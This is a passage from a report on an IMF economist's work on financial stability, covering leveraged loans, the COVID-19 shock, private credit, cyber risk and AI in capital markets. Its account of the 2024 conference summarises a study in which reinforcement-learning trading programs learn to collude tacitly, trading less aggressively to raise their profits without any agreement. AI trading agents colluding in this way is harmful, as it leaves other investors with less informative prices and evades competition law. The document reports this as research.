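The Federal Reserve gave a similar warning six months later, putting leveraged loans at $1.15 trillion, up 20.1 percent during 2018, according to Axios' *The Fed is sounding the alarm on leveraged loans* (2019). At one point during the pandemic, in the spring of 2020, leveraged loan prices had fallen about half as far as in the global financial crisis, and rating agencies raised their default forecasts to recession levels. This supports the claim that the market was fragile, but the shock came from outside it, and central banks stepped in so quickly that it is impossible to know whether these loans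 would have caused wider damage.

### The COVID-19 shock, April 2020

The IMF published its next warning after the shock had happened. Adrian and Natalucci wrote in *COVID-19 Crisis Poses Threat to Financial Stability* (2020) that, at the worst point, the prices of risky assets had fallen at least half as far as in 2008 and 2009. Many stock markets had dropped by 30 percent or more. Investors had pulled about $100 billion out of emerging markets, the fastest reversal on record.

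The IMF now expected the world economy to shrink by 3 percent in 2020, whereas three months earlier it had expected growth of more than 3 percent, according to the IMF (2020). Its growth-at-risk estimate was far worse. In the IMF's *Transcript of April 2020 Global Financial Stability Report Press Briefing* (2020), Adrian put the chance of global growth below −7.4 percent at 5 percent. In October 2019, the same threshold had been 2.6 percent. (The transcript omits the minus sign, but Adrian also mentions a drop of 10 points.)

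In October 2019, six months before the crash, the IMF's measure put the chance of growth below 2.6 percent at only one in twenty. One miss does not refute a forecast that should fail one time in twenty, but this was a very large miss. No financial index could have revealed a new virus at that point. The episode fits the framework's premise that shocks are hard to predict, and it also shows that people can take little comfort from a good growth-at-risk number.

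The work on vulnerabilities did better. Adrian and Natalucci published posts titled "Rising Vulnerabilities May Put Growth at Risk" in October 2019 and "A Call for Vigilance After a Strong Year for Risky Assets" in January 2020. When the shock came, some hedge funds and mortgage funds sold assets so fast that even the market for US government bonds stopped working normally. Liang argued in her 2020 comment that limiting these funds' debt and liquidity risks earlier would have reduced the damage.

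In April 2020, the IMF advised countries to use monetary, fiscal and financial policy together and to coordinate with one another. It said banks should draw on the capital and cash they had built up in better times. By then, central banks had announced more than $6 trillion of support, and the Federal Reserve had promised to buy corporate bonds. According to Gertler, the extra yield on medium-grade US corporate bonds, which had climbed from 2 to nearly 4.25 percentage points, then fell by about a point.

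The feared financial crisis did not follow. In *A Bridge to Economic Recovery*, Adrian later credited monetary easing and massive fiscal support with containing the immediate risks. Natalucci's posts with Adrian also became calmer. In June 2020 the two warned that "Insolvencies Loom Large", but by January 2021 they described financial dangers as "in Check for Now". The warning may have been too gloomy, but it seems more likely that the rescue worked, because markets began to recover after the central banks acted.

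The rescue also created the conditions that the framework associates with later trouble. Natalucci (2022) took up this problem in a conference paper that June, when central banks were raising interest rates. *Rates Normalization Amid Elevated Global Financial Vulnerabilities* begins with the long period of low rates after 2008 and the emergency cuts of 2020. He is its only author, which makes it a rare source for his views alone.

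### Private credit, April 2024

Rising interest rates put pressure on companies that had borrowed through private credit, because most of these loans have floating rates. A company that earns $10 million a year and has $120 million of debt can cover its annual interest at 5 percent, which is $6 million, but not at 9 percent, which is $10.8 million.

*Fast-Growing $2 Trillion Private Credit Market Warrants Closer Watch* (2024), a post that Natalucci co-wrote with Cohen, Ferreira and colleagues, reported that more than a third of borrowers had interest costs above their current earnings. The private credit market had reached $2.1 trillion in 2023, counting money that investors had committed but funds had not yet lent. About three-quarters of it was in the United States.

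The report said that "immediate financial stability risks from private credit appear to be limited". Most funds lock up investors' money for years, so a sudden rush to withdraw can't force them to sell. Banks' direct exposure also looked small, at less than about $200 billion in loans, or under 1 percent of US bank assets. The concern was that the market would keep growing with little oversight, and that nobody had enough data to see how much debt was layered across funds, borrowers and investors.

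The Global Financial Stability Report also raised concerns about newer funds for individual investors, which allow regular withdrawals. Funds often update the value of their loans only once a quarter. Suppose a fund has 100 shares that it values at $100 each, but the loans behind each share are really worth $90. If investors cash out ten shares at $100, the remaining shares are worth only about $89. Investors who suspect this have a reason to leave first. Funds can limit withdrawals, but the report noted that no severe run had tested these limits.

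They recommended better reporting, closer supervision of debt and liquidity, and more cooperation between regulators. The chapter by Cortes and colleagues called for "more intrusive" supervision, which the blog post softened to "more active".

Parts of this warning had come true by 2026. In June, Morgan Stanley capped withdrawals from a $7 billion private credit fund at 5 percent, and Apollo again limited withdrawals from one of its own funds, according to *A Private Credit Veteran Warns 'A Canary in the Coal Mine Is Coming'* (Ehsan, 2026). Natalucci and his co-authors had described such limits as untested. The limits prevent a forced sale of loans, but investors have to wait for their money.

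Defaults have also risen. Randall (2026) reports in *Private credit defaults hit 5-year highs even as fundraising surges* that defaults at four large lenders, Ares, Blackstone, Blue Owl and Golub, were the worst since 2021. Noto (2026) cites figures in *Private Credit Defaults Signal Growing Borrower Stress* from the investment bank Houlihan Lokey, which show that defaults nearly doubled in the third quarter. Healthcare companies were the worst affected.

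Most of the third-quarter increase came from broken covenants, not missed payments. This makes the increase less alarming, since covenants exist to get lenders and borrowers negotiating early. A leveraged loan with few covenants might not show a default at the same stage. But a company that breaks a covenant is usually weaker than its lender expected. Some hedge fund managers also warn of a wave of debt falling due in 2027 and 2028, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds warn of mounting private credit risks as refinancing pressures grow*.

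The larger danger described in the 2024 post was that losses would spread to banks, insurers and pension funds and cut off lending to companies. So far the trouble seems to have stayed mostly among borrowers and fund investors. Fundraising in the second quarter of 2026 was on course for a record year, and in November one analyst thought the dust was "beginning to settle" (Kelly, 2026, *After a tough year, are private credit funds and BDCs in line...*). The post correctly identified where the market was weak, but its worst case has not happened, and the market has yet to go through a severe recession at its present size.

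### Press briefings and talks

At the April 2020 press briefing, Adrian gave the opening statement and answered nearly every question. Natalucci, who joined online, spoke once, when Adrian asked him to add to an answer about the European Central Bank (ECB). He said that countries get "the maximum impact on policy when that is combined also with fiscal policy", which added little to the IMF's official position. He had more time to speak in a podcast released the same day, the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Amid COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), where he argued for a forceful response.

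Natalucci also spoke to Britain's Society of Professional Economists at least twice. The society's two pages are undated, but both mention COP26, the UN climate conference held in Glasgow from 31 October to 13 November 2021. According to the society, he gave an interview before the conference and discussed the unequal supply of vaccines, the risk of money leaving emerging markets, and very low interest rates that might be feeding bubbles. He favoured closer supervision and better disclosure.

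In its summary of the second event, the SPE describes the conference as under way, so the talk probably took place in early November 2021. Natalucci covered crypto assets and climate finance, the subjects of the two analytical chapters published a month earlier. He also spoke about rising inflation expectations, growing weaknesses in nonbank financial institutions, and the risk of a sharp fall in house prices in several countries. The society's pages are good evidence of the subjects he chose, but they summarise his remarks without quoting him.

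## His part in work on cyber risk and artificial intelligence

The April 2024 GFSR had a chapter on cyber risk as well as the one on private credit. Eight people wrote the cyber risk chapter "under the guidance of" Natalucci and Mahvash Qureshi, and Natalucci co-signed the blog post that introduced it. His part in the IMF's work on artificial intelligence (AI) is harder to establish. The main chapter on that subject came out in October 2024, the month Andersen announced Natalucci's new job.

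### Cyber risk, April 2024

A cyber incident is an event that harms the secrecy, accuracy or availability of information on a computer system. It can be an accident, such as an employee emailing a customer list to the wrong address. If it is deliberate, as when a criminal locks a bank's files and demands a ransom, it is called a cyberattack.

*Cyber Risk* (Barbosa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) draws on records of more than 170,000 incidents at about 90,000 companies, which the data provider Advisen collected from news reports, government sources and breach notices. The number of attacks had almost doubled since before the pandemic. Natalucci, Qureshi and Felix Suntheim wrote in their blog post that attacks had "more than doubled". The post's opening appears in beSpacific's *Rising Cyber Threats Pose Serious Concerns for Financial Stability*. The wording in *Cyber Risk* is safer because its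 data can be checked. Some of the increase may come from better reporting, although many firms still keep quiet about attacks to protect their reputations.

Nearly one-fifth of the incidents affected financial firms, and about half of those affected banks. The median direct loss was about $0.4 million, and three-quarters of reported losses were below $2.8 million, but a few were far larger. The credit reporting agency Equifax paid more than $1 billion in penalties after a 2017 breach that affected about 150 million people.

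To estimate how bad the rare cases can be, Barbosa and colleagues modelled the largest loss in each country in each year from 2012 to 2021. They used a generalised extreme value distribution, a curve that engineers often use for rare, extreme outcomes. Its standard form is:

F(x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

F(x) is the probability that the year's largest loss is no more than x. The parameter μ sets the curve's position, σ sets its spread, and ξ controls how quickly the probability falls as losses become very large. The largest loss exceeds x in half of all years when F(x) is 0.5, which makes x the median, and in one year out of ten when F(x) is 0.9.

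| Largest loss in a year | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| All firms, median | $58 million | $141 million |
| All firms, one year in ten | $536 million | $2,490 million |
| Financial firms, median | $21 million | $152 million |
| Financial firms, one year in ten | $285 million | $2,247 million |

These numbers are for the worst-hit firm in a whole country, and only in countries with more than ten recorded incidents a year, so a typical bank should not expect to lose $2.2 billion once a decade. The authors acknowledge that it is hard to estimate the probability of such rare events, and with ten years of data, a few very costly breaches could change the upper estimates a lot.

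Direct losses also leave out lost business and damaged reputations. Barbosa and colleagues looked for signs of this harm in share prices and found that an attack lowered a firm's share price by only 0.1 to 0.2 percent on average, a statistically weak result. For small firms, the fall was 0.3 to almost 0.6 percent. In about 90 percent of cases, the lost market value was still larger than the firm's reported direct loss.

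### How an attack could become systemic

A loss of $2.5 billion could ruin a company, but it is small relative to the financial system. JPMorgan Chase alone spends $15 billion a year on technology. An attack can threaten financial stability only if the damage spreads beyond the firm attacked, and Barbosa and colleagues describe three ways this could happen.

One way a cyberattack can weaken a bank is by reducing customers' confidence in it. If hackers publish a bank's customer records without taking any money, the bank is as solvent as before, but some customers may doubt that their deposits are safe and move them. If enough of them do, the bank must raise cash quickly and may have to sell assets at a loss, so their doubts can make the bank less safe. Natalucci and his co-authors reported some evidence of such withdrawals at smaller banks, according to Central Banking's *IMF officials warn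 cyber risks are growing*.

An attack could also disable a payment system, a clearing house or a large cloud provider that nobody else could replace at short notice. Healthy banks would then be unable to pay each other. Finally, damage can spread between firms, because banks that run the same software share its flaws, and a bank that cannot make its payments leaves its counterparties short of cash.

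Their best example is the November 2023 ransomware attack on the US arm of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the country's largest bank. The attack temporarily disrupted trades in US government bonds. They acknowledge that no cyber incident had yet become systemic, so this part of their argument rests on reasoning and near misses. In the monitoring framework that Natalucci co-wrote in 2019, the attack would count as the shock and dependence on a few providers as the vulnerability.

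They also examined what makes a firm more likely to suffer a cyber incident, using data on 16,945 firms in 42 countries from 2014 to 2022. On average, a firm had a 1.2 percent chance of an incident each year. The chance was about 0.5 percent where telecommunications are as limited as in Malawi and more than 2 percent where they are as developed as in Spain. Geopolitical tension was associated with a similar increase in risk. Incidents were rarer in countries with more developed cyber laws, and firms attacked in the previous two years were less likely to be attacked again, probably because they had improved their defences. These are correlations, and reporting habits differ between countries, so Spain may have more recorded incidents than Malawi partly because its firms disclose more of them.

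The chapter already treated AI as both a help and a threat. Banks can use it to spot unusual payments, but criminals can use generative AI, which produces text, code or images, to write convincing messages or imitate a person's face and voice. In one case reported in early 2024, scammers used a group video call with faked participants to persuade employees of a multinational firm to transfer HK$200 million, about $26 million.

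A bank pays for its own losses from an attack but not for the losses it passes on to other banks, so it may spend less on security than the financial system needs. Barbosa and colleagues therefore wanted countries to adopt a national cybersecurity strategy and suitable rules, train enough specialists and share information across borders. They also wanted firms to report incidents to their supervisors and rehearse how they would keep operating during an attack, and supervisors to hold board members responsible. At the time, only about half of the countries in an IMF survey of central banks and supervisors had a cyber strategy for the financial sector or dedicated regulations, according to BusinessDay.

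### The conference of June 2024

On 18 June 2024, the IMF and the Wharton Initiative on Financial Policy and Regulation (WIFPR), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania's business school, held a one-day conference in Washington on technology, AI and cyber risk. Suntheim presented the cyber chapter. Natalucci moderated a policy panel and gave the concluding remarks, according to the programme from WIFPR (2024). His panellists came from Singapore's central bank, JPMorgan Chase, the consulting firm Oliver Wyman and the Institute of International Finance, an association of financial firms.

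The programme lists his roles but not his remarks or the organisers' names, so it doesn't show what he thought or whether he helped to plan the event.

The first research paper of the day was *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji. They simulated a market in which several traders know something about an asset's true value. Each trader is a reinforcement-learning program, which tries different actions and gradually favours those that have earned the most. The programs learn to trade less aggressively than they would if they were competing, and so earn higher profits, even though they cannot communicate and nobody instructs them to cooperate.

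An example with invented numbers shows why traders can profit from restraint. A share trades at $100, and two traders know it is worth $112. Every 1,000 shares they buy together raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price.

| Shares bought by A and B | Final price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 and 4,000 | $108.00 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| 3,000 and 3,000 | $106.00 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
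| 4,500 and 3,000 | $107.50 | $20,250 | $13,500 |

The top row is the competitive outcome, in which neither trader can gain by changing only their own order. Both do better if they buy only 3,000 shares each, but then each is tempted to buy 4,500 at the other's expense. Human traders might solve this problem with a secret agreement.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two ways in which trading programs can reach a similar result without an agreement. When prices are informative enough, a program can infer from them that a rival has traded too heavily, and it responds by trading heavily itself. The programs learn that trading too heavily now reduces their later profits. When prices are noisier, programs can mistakenly learn to be too cautious. A program that loses money on a large order through bad luck rarely tries one again, even though large orders would have been profitable on average. If all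 the programs learn this, they all trade less and all profit.

Other investors lose in both cases. In the example, the price stops at $106 instead of $108, so investors learn less from it about what the share is worth. Such collusion is also awkward for regulators, because competition law usually depends on evidence of an agreement, and here there isn't one. The result comes from simulations with fairly simple programs, so it shows that collusion is possible, not that it happens in actual markets.

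### AI in capital markets, October 2024

The IMF's own study of AI and trading followed four months later as a chapter of the October GFSR, *Advances in Artificial Intelligence* (Abbas, Conde Vitureira and colleagues, 2024). Eleven people wrote it "under the oversight of Charles Cohen and Jason Wu", and the credits do not mention Natalucci. He may have had some influence on the early work, since he moderated a panel on related subjects in June and was still co-signing IMF blog posts in July, but this is too little evidence to attribute the chapter's views to him.

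Financial firms have used machine learning, software that finds patterns in data, for about twenty years. Abbas and colleagues wanted to know what generative AI and other recent advances would change. There was hardly any good data on the new technology, so they interviewed traders and regulators and looked for indirect signs of adoption.

One of these signs was a growing number of patent applications on high-speed trading and portfolio management that mentioned AI or machine learning. But the patent office may reject an application, the firm may never use the invention, and the same invention can appear several times if the firm files in several countries.

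The hiring figures show a smaller increase than the authors' description of rising demand suggests. In 2019, 4.5 percent of job advertisements for traders, portfolio managers and similar roles in the US financial industry mentioned AI. The share peaked at 6.6 percent in 2022 and fell to 4.9 percent in 2023, 0.4 percentage points above its 2019 level.

Exchange-traded funds that let AI choose their investments were tiny, holding less than $1 billion in total. But trading firms had told a Dutch regulator that 80 to 100 percent of their algorithms on the Euronext exchange used machine learning in some way. Both can be true because an algorithm can use machine learning to produce a signal and leave the decision to a person or a simpler program. Everyone the IMF interviewed expected people to stay involved for the next three to five years, especially in large investment decisions.

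Abbas and colleagues concluded that most current uses of AI extended existing methods and that bigger changes were a concern for the medium to long term. They thought AI could improve risk management, make assets easier to trade and help supervisors notice trouble sooner. Sudden jumps in the price of a single US share, unrelated to the wider market, had become rarer as algorithmic trading grew. That is encouraging, but it is evidence about computer trading in general and is of little use for judging newer AI.

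The risk closest to Natalucci's earlier work is that many investors might sell at once. If investors use models trained on similar data, the models may react to a shock in the same way, either all selling within seconds or shutting down and leaving no buyers. Electronic trading had already made it easier to trade in the US government bond market on most days, but it may also have led to rare, extreme breakdowns. The Fed's policy committee had discussed one such episode, the October 2014 swing in that market, at a meeting Natalucci attended.

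AI may also push more trading towards nonbank financial institutions, such as hedge funds, which can adopt it with fewer restrictions than banks but are harder for supervisors to monitor. Nonbanks already held over half of the world's financial assets. The other two risks, which overlap with the cyber chapter, are dependence on a few suppliers of computing power and language models, and the use of AI for fraud and false information. Cloud services had about 205 hours of disruption in 2023, up from about 134 in 2022.

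The authors thought much existing regulation already covered these dangers, but they recommended some additions. Exchanges should review their circuit breakers, the rules that halt trading after a sharp price move, and the margin that traders must post as security. Regulators should collect more data on large traders, including nonbanks, ask firms to map the outside suppliers they depend on, and agree on which AI suppliers are critical. Mapping suppliers is probably the most practical of these steps, because it would help in any outage, even if AI never takes over trading.

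By late 2026, the IMF's cyber warnings had become more urgent, and its main concern about AI in markets had changed. In May the fund called cybersecurity a core financial stability issue, according to PYMNTS's *IMF Recommends New Resilience Standards to Counter AI Cyberattacks*. In October its managing director, Georgieva (2026), warned in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* that AI now speeds up both the discovery of software flaws and the attacks that exploit them. But the greatest worry about AI and share prices was now the finances of the AI industry itself, which the 2024 chapter had not listed among its four main risks. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, reviewed 14 deals since 2023 in which AI firms had received about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future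 revenue commitments. If a firm at the centre of these deals does badly, its backers could lose both their investment and the sales they were counting on. This danger comes from debt and high share prices, and it is not evidence about whether AI models will all sell at once.

### AI at the Andersen Institute

AI has been one of the Andersen Institute's themes since its launch, along with climate change, geopolitics and demographics. In Andersen's launch announcement, Natalucci said the institute aimed to "influence public discourse", but he did not comment on AI. Andersen's biography of him lists AI as a theme he focuses on but does not give his opinion of it.

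There is no known interview or article from 2025 or 2026 in which he gives his own view of AI's effect on growth, jobs or share prices. One published conversation with him, Andersen's *US Tariff Policy and What It Means for Global Business*, is about trade.

The institute also studied tariffs in a project that used AI as a research tool. After the United States sharply raised tariffs in early 2025, the institute wanted to know how large companies were responding. Executives discuss their responses on earnings calls, where they present quarterly results to investors, but reading nearly 1,500 transcripts by hand would have taken months. Andersen's *Transforming Economic Intelligence*, an undated case study, describes how the firm's consultants analyzed the transcripts with large language models on software from the data company Palantir.

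A model first classified each transcript by whether it discussed tariffs, directly or indirectly. If it did, a second pass recorded 39 variables, covering topics such as higher costs, price rises, changes of supplier and investment plans. An executive might, for example, say "we are moving some sourcing out of Asia" without using the word "tariff". The first stage should still catch the reference if the context is clear, and the second should record a change in the supply chain. Any call that the first stage misses never reaches the second, so the error carries through to the final results.

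Andersen reports that the institute can now finish in hours analyses that once took months. It also reports, as a check on accuracy, that profit margins had fallen further in the sectors whose executives complained most about tariffs. This supports the overall pattern but is weaker evidence about individual companies, because mistakes in coding single transcripts can cancel out across a sector. A more direct test would have people code a sample of the same transcripts and count the disagreements, but the case study includes no such comparison or error rate.

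The account comes from a company advertising its consulting services. It does not mention Natalucci and quotes only the institute's unnamed head of research. As chief executive, Natalucci was responsible for the institute's work, but it is unknown whether he designed the method or chose the variables.
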